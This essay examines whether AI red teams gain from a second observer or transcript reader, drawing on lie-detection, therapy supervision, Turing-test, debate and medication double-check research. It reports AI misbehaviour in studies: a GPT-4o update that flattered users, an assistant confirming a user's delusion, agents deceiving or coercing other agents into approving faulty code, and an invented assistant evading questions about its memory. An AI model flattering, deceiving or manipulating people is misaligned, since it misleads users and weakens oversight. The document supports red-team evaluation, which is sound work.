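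*Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients alliance* describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies by Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel (2007), who found that therapists expected patients to rate the alliance 0.63 standard deviations lower than the patients did. Therapists' and patients' views correlated at only 0.36, so they shared about 13 percent of their variation. Because therapists overrate their skill but underrate the relationship, a team couldn't correct for bias by making every self-report a bit less favourable.

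Outside judges cannot simply serve as the standard either. In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, Jaeken, Zech and colleagues (2017) accept that therapists rate their own skills differently than judges do. But they compared novice helpers' self-ratings with their clients' ratings instead, on the grounds that clients' ratings are better than judges' at predicting how well therapy works.

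In a test of whether an assistant encourages dependence, lonely users are the closest counterparts to those clients. Because Ruth has only played a lonely user and Tomas has only read about one, the company may need to ask its users how the assistant affects them, even when Ruth and Tomas agree.

### What a red team can borrow

The clinical research doesn't show whether Tomas would catch a lie that Ruth had missed, or whether he would be right more often than she was. Nearly all the trials tested supervision as a way to teach therapists. In the studies that Schreyer and colleagues reviewed, therapists under active supervision had on average about nine 72-minute supervision sessions over 13 weeks. If testers learn in a similar way, regular feedback on their conversations might make them better at the job, which would be useful even if the person giving the feedback never caught a lie.

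Recordings seem good enough for teaching. On this evidence, a company that could afford only an occasional observer would have little reason to require the observer to be present during the conversation, except to suggest questions.

Dadlani's procedure would be easy to adapt. Ruth and Tomas could separately fill in the same short form before discussing the session, with items such as "reassured the assistant", "dropped a question after it objected" and "excused a vague answer". If Ruth ticked an item that Tomas hadn't, she could explain what he couldn't see in the log. If he ticked one that she hadn't, they could find the passage and read it together. If the wording was too unclear to tell who was right, they could rerun that part of the conversation.

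## Testers, users and transcript readers judging AI systems

A typed conversation with an AI system leaves a complete record, so researchers can show an onlooker nearly everything the participant saw. The participants in these studies are mostly ordinary users who want help, volunteers trying to tell people from machines, or paid judges questioning an AI system that may be defending a wrong answer. None of them spent two hours looking for manipulation, as Ruth did, but unlike the subjects of the lie-detection and therapy studies, they all dealt with AI systems.

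### What users approve of

Ruth plays Martin to find out what the assistant would do to someone like him. Real users also leave some evidence of this when they give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with an AI classifier's later assessments of the conversations.

The classifier looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The user might let Claude decide who is right and wrong. The user might also hand over personal decisions and send messages Claude had written. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the classifier found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300.

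The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the classifier found moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, so they seem to have liked what an outside classifier rated as risky.

The pattern was different when the conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still approved more often than average, but users who had taken on value judgments that weren't their own or had acted against their values approved much less often than average.

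Much of that drop probably comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They relied partly on expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and a user who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs up. A user who has come to believe that colleagues are spying on him doesn't yet see anything to regret. The exception therefore shows that users complain about harm they have noticed, but not that they notice most of it.

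When users and a classifier disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone who was right. A man who wants help writing to his sister and gets a good letter may have good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

When flagging users who treated the AI as an authority, the classifier wrongly included many who did the reverse and made the AI call them "Master". More than 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human rating unless that rating was "severe".

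An outside judge may not object to what the user enjoys, either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's replies so that developers can train the assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not reduce the share of disempowering replies, nor did it increase it much. Developers often train such models on human preferences, so this one may reflect some of the users' tastes even though it took no part in the conversations.

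### Failures that users don't mention

Users also let many ordinary failures pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user's reaction made the failure clearly visible in only 12 percent, and the rest were mixed.

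In some silent failures, the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In others, it answered a different question from the one the user meant. In the most common type, the "walkaway", the user abruptly left.

A user who walks away may have noticed the failure. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. The share of invisible failures fell to 50 percent when Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations. Their figures are good evidence that a company can't rely on complaints to find failures, but weaker evidence that participants are poor judges.

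They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The newer models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible. But these were all single-message conversations, so no user had a chance to react to the new replies.

Red teamers, unlike users, are asked for a verdict. Ruth had to rate the assistant's honesty on a form, and she rated it too generously. Potts and Sudhof measured a different problem, silence, though a tester without such a form might easily have stayed silent too.

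### What OpenAI's testers felt

The best-known example supporting hands-on judgment is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. The company publicly explained why its review had missed the problem.

According to OpenAI, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account in his link blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers' impressions on the basis of the automated tests and A/B results.

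The testers' unease supports listening to people who have talked with the model, although the users in the A/B test had also talked with it and liked it. Testers were there to evaluate the model, so they may have cared less about its praise. A user who wrote a business plan last night has more reason to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant than a tester who pastes in an invented one. Ruth was somewhere in between, because she had based Martin partly on a bad year of her own.

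The automated tests were also a poor way to assess outside judgment. OpenAI had no specific evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, in models it was deploying, which is partly why the test results looked good. A transcript reader told to count unearned compliments might have found the fault quickly.

According to OpenAI, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some of the expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Their feeling was useful as a reason to investigate further. Heimann thought an analyst's feelings were useful in much the same way.

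We also know about the testers' unease only because the update went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they felt that way about half of all updates, their unease would have been weak evidence of a problem with this one.

### The displaced Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a witness and decides whether the witness is a person or a machine. In the displaced version, other people make the same decision by reading the transcript. Researchers can compare the readers' verdicts directly with the judge's, and they know the right answer.

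In the first experiment, published in 2024, participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, while transcript readers were right 48.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers agreed with the original judge in 55 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But the participants and readers came from different populations, so the gap in accuracy may have had nothing to do with their roles.

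The team repeated the comparison a year later, drawing both groups from the same pool of students (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, *Judging the Judges*). 111 students took part in 616 conversations of up to five minutes each, and another 50 read 50 transcripts each. This time the participants were right 64 percent of the time and the readers 60 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The difference could still be real. The test statistic of 0.866 implies a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true gap could be from roughly five points in favour of readers to 13 in favour of participants. A gap as large as the 16 points in the first experiment looks unlikely.

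Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which got only 49 percent right, and they concluded that it was a significantly worse judge than the humans. However, their figures can be split into discrimination and threshold, as in the lie-detection experiments, by counting "machine" as the suspicious answer.

| | Participants | Transcript readers | GPT-4o as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
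| Judged correctly | 64% | 60% | 49% |
| Machines called machines | 60% | 53% | 25% |
| People called machines | 29% | 27% | 8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.04 |

By this calculation, GPT-4o distinguished people from machines about as well as the human readers did. It scored badly because it called 81 percent of the witnesses human, when nearly two-thirds of them were machines. A lower threshold for calling a witness a machine might have fixed most of that. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows the same bell-shaped distribution for both kinds of witness, and it pools judges who may have differed, so the small differences in d′ mean little.

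The human readers were no more suspicious than the participants and, if anything, were slightly more willing to call a witness human. In lie detection, by contrast, onlookers doubted speakers more than conversation partners did. Perhaps calling a stranger a machine in a game doesn't feel like an accusation, so participants have no reason to be lenient.

Participants had several advantages but seem to have made little use of them. They chose the questions and, unlike readers, could see how long the witness took to reply. Rathi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known which questions to ask. Both groups often judged by tone. One judge was completely confident that a witness was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob", but the witness was GPT-4o, instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes. Readers judged that version to be human 84 percent of the time, more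 often than they judged real people to be human.

### Longer conversations and machine readers

Later tests give little reason to think that participants have improved. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the person. When the researchers told the models to adopt a humanlike persona, judges couldn't reliably tell them from people, and they picked one of the models as the human more often than they picked the real people. According to UC San Diego, models also passed as human in 15-minute conversations.

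*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment that recorded judges' opinions as the conversation went on. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make the imitation harder, but the model still passed. Across 36 games, judges gave 178 assessments, of which 37 percent were right, 39 percent were wrong and 24 percent were undecided. Only 8 percent of their final assessments were undecided. Excluding undecided assessments, judges were right 49 percent of the time overall and 52 percent at the end. More conversation seems to have made them more willing to choose but not noticeably more accurate, though 36 final assessments are too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

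Ruth became more settled in her view of the assistant over two hours too. That is no evidence that the view was correct.

Some machines reading transcripts have identified the human much more accurately than the people who held the conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from a Turing test in which each judge talked to a person and a machine side by side. The judges correctly picked the person 54.6 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same pairs, was correct 77.9 percent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was correct 89.4 percent of the time.

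So the judges obtained useful evidence but failed to recognise it, much as players of the detective game RogueAI missed signs of deception that a simple rule about wording caught. But this comparison had no human readers, only people taking part in the conversations and AI systems reading the transcripts. The better AI readers were also newer than the models they were judging, and may have seen those models' writing in training. Some AI readers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than guessing, so reading from outside the conversation was clearly not enough.

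The successful readers had different weaknesses. When the machine witness played an introverted, nerdy student, Opus's accuracy fell from 96 to 59 percent, and the human judges' fell from 69 to 40 percent. GPTZero was hardly affected, but its accuracy was only 59 percent on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that Opus identified every time. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of modern language models, which ELIZA's canned replies lack.

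An AI reader might therefore help a red team when the fault shows in the wording. It is less clear that statistical patterns would expose the assistant's evasive answer about its memory, since evasive and honest sentences can be equally typical of a language model. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship between a transcript's length and how accurately it was judged.

### Does it help to ask the questions yourself?

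The answer to a Turing test is hard to check during the conversation. Red teams often ask about something more definite, such as whether the assistant keeps a memory. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to the red teams' task. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they couldn't read but the AI models advising them could.

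In a "consultancy", one AI model argued for a single answer, which was wrong in about half the cases. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, so the judges would know if a model made one up, but the models could still choose misleading quotations.

The judges sometimes took part, questioning the consultant or commenting between rounds of the debate, and sometimes read a finished transcript. In the finished consultancies, GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions, so the human judge was in roughly Tomas's position, reading the results of someone else's questioning. The same 21 judges worked in every arrangement and gave 953 verdicts in the main test.

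Khan and colleagues found that judges in debates were exactly as accurate when they only read as when they took part. In consultancies, there was no significant difference either. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who takes part can steer the discussion towards whatever still seems uncertain.

They then went through all 161 wrong verdicts to find the causes. In the consultancy cases, missing evidence was a much bigger problem than trust. The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer in 74 percent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, and went along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence in only 14 percent. These figures combine readers and participants, so we can't tell whether taking part made anyone more trusting.

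Judges often didn't get the evidence they asked for. A judge might ask whether anything in the story counted against the consultant's answer and get another quotation that seemed to support it. The judge then couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had nothing else to show, or was hiding the passage that would settle the matter.

A second informed source helped judges more than the chance to ask questions. Judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates, where the opposing model could quote the missing passage. In Ruth's session, the assistant's instructions similarly supply the missing information by stating that the assistant has no memory.

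In one of the experiments, AI models acting as judges became more accurate in consultancies with more rounds of questioning, because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. Ruth may therefore have given up too early, even if a different questioner would have done no better with the same number of questions.

These results depend on how well the AI defends a falsehood. In the earlier experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who dealt with human experts were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. With AI experts, they were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. The AI consultants argued much less convincingly for wrong answers than the human ones did, so judges had less need of an opposing debater. Falsehoods from more capable models could well be harder to detect, both for the person questioning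 the model and for the person reading the transcript.

The consultants also had no choice about which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. An assistant in ordinary use could give its own answer, so Ruth would probably meet fewer persistent defenses of false answers than these judges did.

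### Whom the influence is aimed at

Outside judgment looked most useful in the study of Claude's users, where the influence was personal. The assistant confirmed one user's suspicions about their colleagues. A stranger reading the exchange doesn't share those suspicions and gains nothing from having them confirmed.

In the Turing tests, by contrast, a machine that wrote like a casual young person could fool anyone who read its messages. A well-chosen quotation could do the same in a consultancy. Readers who took no part in the conversation were no better protected against either.

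Asking questions, rather than reading someone else's, has a separate effect. It should help when the participant knows what to ask, the answer is hard to fake, and the other questioner wouldn't have asked the same thing. The Turing-test judges didn't seem to know what to ask. In the consultancies, the AI model controlled the evidence the judge asked for. Hartwig's trained police recruits did far better because they already had evidence about the suspect and knew when to bring it up.

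If this explanation is right, an observer should add most to a test of flattery or emotional dependence, and less to a test of whether the assistant misstates its own features. A copy of the specification and a list of good questions may help more than another person in the second kind of test. This is an interpretation of results from very different tasks, since none of these studies varied both who was being influenced and how useful it was to ask questions. OpenAI's testers are a partial exception, because some sensed that something was off even though the model was presumably flattering them too.

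### How far readers agree with one another

Two people who read the same transcript may not reach the same verdict. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of cases in which the two judges agree, and e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

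In the second displaced Turing test, readers agreed with one another (κ = 0.54) more than with the people who had held the conversations (κ = 0.43), but they were no more accurate. The readers may have shared the same mistakes, or the participants may have used something that wasn't in the text, such as the timing of the replies.

Agreement was much lower when people looked for attempts at influence. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to persuade, deceive or coerce other AI agents in tasks such as getting faulty code approved. They then paid 247 people to read 300 of the transcripts, and two people read each of 53 transcripts.

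Readers first answered up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had made a threat. Pairs of readers gave the same answer 68 percent of the time, for a κ of 0.27. They agreed more about threats (0.39) than about whether the agent had gone beyond neutral presentation and tried to persuade (0.17). Ruth's assistant never threatened anyone, and its remark that the question hurt a little is closer to persuasion, on which readers agreed least.

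The readers then saw an AI scorer's findings and said whether each was correct. They agreed 76 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.14. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement, because readers answered "correct" so often. The equivalent figure for the first set of questions is about 56 percent. Agreement of 76 percent was therefore only slightly better than chance, and the lower κ doesn't mean that readers became more careless.

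Smith and colleagues examined 48 cases in which readers had disagreed with the AI scorer. Twelve were the scorer's mistakes, but almost all the rest came from ambiguous definitions. For example, the scorer counted any offer to change a proposal, while readers stopped counting such offers once the other side had rejected the proposal. Ruth and Tomas could have the same trouble with "evasive" if nobody has said whether a vague but true answer counts.

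A red team shouldn't treat agreement as a goal in itself, though. Potts and Sudhof had two AI models classify failures in the ChatGPT conversations. The models agreed moderately well when they read the transcripts (κ of 0.62) and better (0.84) when they saw only a list of signals that AI models had already marked in each conversation, such as an expression of frustration. When they saw both the list and the transcript, agreement was 0.77. The higher agreement without transcripts doesn't necessarily mean that either model was more accurate.

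Combining verdicts can improve accuracy if the judges make different mistakes. When Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six human judges on each debate question, accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Accuracy fell slightly when they pooled repeated verdicts from a single AI model on consultancies.

Pooling judgements lowers accuracy when most judges are fooled in the same way. Readers in the second displaced Turing test recognised the informal version of GPT-4o as a machine 16 percent of the time. A majority vote of five such readers, each judging independently, would be right about 3 percent of the time.

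## How observers lose their independence

A second judge adds little if both make the same mistakes, and colleagues who work closely may come to share mistakes. Critics of double-checking in hospitals also argue that a second checker takes up time and makes the first less careful. A company could likewise object that Tomas costs a second salary, may change how Ruth works, and may end up repeating her verdict.

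### What a second verdict can add

Suppose Ruth performs like the average conversation partner in the lie-detection experiments, catching 37 percent of lies and wrongly doubting 32 percent of truths, and Tomas like the average onlooker, with 49 and 40 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the team flags a statement if either of them doubts it. The team misses a lie only when both of them miss it:

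lies caught = 1 − (1 − 0.37) × (1 − 0.49) = 0.68

truths wrongly flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.59

If the team flags a statement only when both doubt it, multiplying the rates gives 0.37 × 0.49 = 0.18 for lies and 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 for truths.

| | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 37% | 32% |
| Tomas alone | 49% | 40% |
| Either flags | 68% | 59% |
| Both flag | 18% | 13% |

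The increase from 49 to 68 percent comes mostly from the "either flags" rule lowering the team's threshold. Discrimination (d′) is about 0.2 under both rules, no better than Tomas manages alone, so the company could get much the same result without a second judge by telling Tomas to be more suspicious.

If ten out of a hundred statements were lies, the "either flags" rule would produce about 60 flags, only seven of them correct. The "both flag" rule would produce about 13, two of them correct. The first rule makes sense if the team can check a flag with little effort.

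If Ruth also misses every lie that Tomas misses, the two judges together catch 49 percent of the lies, the same as Tomas alone. If their misses overlap as little as possible, they would catch 86 percent. Keeping them in separate rooms doesn't determine where they fall in this range, because some lies are hard for everyone to spot.

A team could estimate how much two judges' misses overlap by planting known falsehoods. Out of 100 planted falsehoods, independent judges with these rates would both miss about 32, while judges whose misses overlapped completely would both miss 51. A second judge who often disagrees with the first is not necessarily useful. In the first displaced Turing test, readers agreed with the original judges barely more often than chance, but they were no more accurate than if they had guessed.

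### Absorbing the interlocutor's view

In 1955 the American psychoanalyst Harold Searles argued that what happens between a patient and a therapist is often reflected in what happens between the therapist and the supervisor. This reflection later became known as parallel process. A trainee whose patient makes her feel helpless might present the case in a way that leaves her supervisor feeling helpless too. Searles thought supervisors could use such feelings to learn about the therapy, much as Heimann thought analysts could use their own feelings to learn about their patients.

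Suppose Tomas asks Ruth why she stopped asking the assistant about its memory. She says the question makes her feel accused, so he apologises and moves on. Tomas has now treated Ruth as she treated the assistant, and the team still doesn't know why she stopped asking.

The evidence for parallel process is thin. *Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, a 2010 review, found 17 data-based studies of the working alliance between supervisors and trainees, but only one of parallel process. In *Parallel Process in Multicultural Supervision*, Zetzer (2015) describes two articles published back to back in 2012. Tracey, Bludworth and Glidden-Tracey provided evidence for parallel process in one, and Watkins raised doubts in the other.

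A repeated pattern could also have a simpler cause, such as Tomas being polite to everyone or Ruth disliking criticism whatever she has been testing. To show that the pattern came from the assistant, a team would need to find that Tomas and Ruth's meetings went differently after sessions with different assistants.

As a remedy, Tracey, quoted in GoodTherapy's *Understanding Parallel Process in Supervision*, suggests that the supervisor talk openly about communication between the trainee and client, and between the trainee and supervisor. Tomas could say, "I dropped that question when you objected, as you did when the assistant objected," but only if he had noticed the pattern.

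It is easier to limit what Tomas sees before he judges. In the invented session, he had Ruth's notes on his screen throughout. The notes were useful evidence of how her view had changed, so the team shouldn't withhold them altogether. He could write his own verdict before opening them, then record any change of mind separately.

### Playing to the observer

An observer can also affect the evidence before anyone judges it. *Third-Party Observation in Psychotherapy* found that therapists were likely to skew how they conducted a session when someone observed it. This was true whether the observers were instructors or trainees, in the room or elsewhere, and watching live or later. Patients' decisions may also have contributed. According to the review, observation has substantial benefits, and there are ways to reduce the harm. Because it is a selective narrative review, it doesn't give a reliable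 estimate of how often this skewing happens or how much it matters.

Airline pilots may respond to an audience as well. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, but the captain flew 37 of these flights and the first officer 23. An imbalance that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Dismukes and Berman suggest that some captains may have chosen to fly because they knew someone would be watching, though captains also take more flights for other reasons, such as bad weather.

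Ruth might therefore test differently when Tomas is watching. She might try showier attacks, or avoid a gentle approach that would look weak on his screen. She might also ask the fourth question, which would be an improvement. Either way, the company would learn less from the session about what happens to a lonely man when nobody is watching.

Replacing Tomas with a transcript reader wouldn't necessarily solve this, since the review found skewing with delayed observation too. The company could tell testers that it keeps every log and may read any of them, then choose the sessions at random afterwards. Ruth would still know that someone might read her logs, but she couldn't behave better only in the sessions that get read. To measure the effect of a live observer, the company could assign Tomas to a random half of her sessions and compare how often she repeats an unanswered question with and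 without him.

### Relying on the other person

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Ruth might let a doubtful answer pass because she expects Tomas to catch it in the log, while Tomas assumes she had a reason to let it pass.

Hospitals have long relied on two people to check medicines. In an independent double-check, each nurse works through the prescription, dose and preparation without knowing what the other found. In a primed check, one nurse first shares information with the other, such as the dose she has calculated, and the second nurse may then see what she expects.

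*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes her team's observations of 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses to children in hospital. Policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70 percent of the doses. Only 1 percent of checks were independent, and in 93 percent the nurses shared information. Double-checking as the nurses did it was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show whether they work.

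The result was different when the rules let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose. Doses they chose to double-check had 29 errors per hundred, compared with 37 for the others. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would make the second check more useful than one done to satisfy a rule.

An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, suggests how a required check loses its value. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and primed checking developed as a way to get both signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat every step when the dose had been right on Wednesday and hadn't changed. An observer's signature on a red-team form could become a similar formality, especially after ten uneventful sessions.

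Westbrook leads a coalition working to end mandatory double-checks in hospitals. She cites an American children's intensive care unit where errors did not rise over the 40 months after it dropped them for high-risk medicines. She also reports that nurses in her team's simulation were 10 percent less likely to find planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone.

That last figure measures how each nurse performed as the first of two checkers, not what the pair found together. Across the whole experiment of 82 nurses, independent pairs found 78 percent of the planted errors and single checkers found 66 percent. Two nurses who each found 66 percent would together have found about 89 percent if they had missed errors independently of each other. The pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain over a single checker.

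Only experienced nurses clearly benefited from independent double-checking. Their detection rate rose from 63 percent when checking alone to 83 percent. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73 percent alone and 67 percent with double-checking, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairing two new testers may therefore be a poor substitute for training one of them properly.

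### Seeing the first person's answer

A laboratory study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), gives more favourable evidence on second checks. People searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare target letter. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

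In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent. This is slightly more than the 64 percent that the formula predicts for two independent solo inspectors. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

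In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. Cymek had in fact scripted the marks, which were almost always right. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors, who knew someone would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds. The second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms.

In the last quarter of the task, the scripted marks disappeared although the targets were still there. The second inspectors found about as many of these targets as people working alone, and the pairs together still found 67 percent. Seeing a partner's answers changed how people worked but did not make the second check useless. In Cymek's earlier research with Manzey, though, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's answers while doing other tasks cut their effort substantially. Tomas should therefore probably avoid other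 work, such as answering email, while he watches Ruth's session.

Cymek's inspectors were looking for letters that were either in the image or not. "Evasive" is harder to define, so Tomas may have more reason to defer to Ruth about it than the inspectors had to defer to a partner.

### When the second person keeps quiet

Noticing an error doesn't help if the observer says nothing. On the 60 flights, Berman recorded 899 departures from the airlines' procedures, and the pilots corrected or discussed only 18 percent of them. Most of the 899 departures were trivial. In a sample of about half the flights, 89 percent of departures had no visible consequence beyond a slightly weaker safeguard.

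When monitoring, captains caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1 percent. Dismukes and Berman take this as a reason to encourage first officers to speak up. Some first officers may have noticed a deviation and kept quiet to avoid making the cockpit tense, but the figures don't distinguish deviations they noticed and didn't mention from those they missed. Captains and first officers may also have made different kinds of mistakes when flying, some easier to spot than others.

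Rank causes similar problems in hospitals. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and that sharing a check can make each nurse feel less responsible for it. So asking Tomas to interrupt Ruth may not work well if she is senior to him.

Dismukes and Berman recommend making the duty to challenge a formal part of the monitoring pilot's job. A red team could require Tomas to send a prompt whenever a direct question goes unanswered twice. He would then be following a rule instead of criticising a senior colleague, and Ruth could still decline the prompt if she gave a reason.

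### Naming someone responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. It compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

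Programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. With two of the less capable models, the gap was about five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

An AI system read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for all three behaviours, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to four. These behaviours explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

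The system that read the transcripts already knew how each program had performed, which might have influenced what it found. Srinivasan and colleagues told it not to reason backwards from the result and to support each finding with a quotation. They could have tested for this influence by having a second reader classify the transcripts without knowing the results.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document written by the manager with a safety lead, a single coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. Naming a lead without the document worked well with three of the five models on the sepsis task, but unevenly with the other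 two.

Ruth and Tomas judge the same conversation, whereas each of these coders built a separate part of a program, so the experiment is only a loose guide to a human red team. It still suggests giving one named person both responsibility for the final verdict and the power to order another test, instead of telling two people that honesty is everyone's job.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, check the automation and avoid errors. Putting Tomas's name on a form may change little unless he accepts the responsibility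 and has time to act on it.

### Persuaded by the same text

Tomas reads the same replies Ruth did, so a plausible one can mislead them both, even if he never speaks to her and works as hard as he would alone.

The closest evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that an automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow the aid's instructions when other information showed the instructions were wrong.

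Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions from a cockpit aid, but it didn't help them catch problems the aid hadn't reported. Similarly, a warning that the assistant may say false things might help Tomas resist a false answer but not notice a missing one. The comparison is indirect, since a cockpit aid doesn't flatter its users or claim to be hurt.

For factual questions, the team can borrow from independent dose calculation, in which a second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. Before opening the log, Tomas could use the specification to list what the assistant should tell Martin about memory, privacy and its other limits. He would then check the replies against this list instead of judging whether each one sounded reasonable. The list would also help him notice omissions.

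A specification can't define how much warmth is too much. To judge this, the team could try giving a reader only Martin's side of the conversation. The reader would see him ask three times whether the assistant would remember him, then apologise and never ask again. They couldn't tell whether the assistant had lied, but they could ask why he apologised without having read the reply that made the apology seem natural.

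## How to staff and run a red team with both roles

The best-documented red teams already separate talking to the model from judging the conversation, usually by sending the log to someone else to judge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 works on red teaming, 38 of which cover testing by people. Some of the 228 describe only a prompting role, while others describe separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. The review lists 14 of the human exercises as individual and five as team-based.

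A team exercise doesn't necessarily include an observer. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024, where two teams of high scorers from an earlier event attacked AI features in office software. They had to make the software misbehave and then assess how useful a list of risk categories had been. Neither task required one member to watch another.

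### How teams divide the work today

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes its staffing in unusual detail. In the study, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break a particular rule. The tester first recorded whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Two annotators then read the conversation, rated it on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons and added a third rating, and the researchers kept all three.

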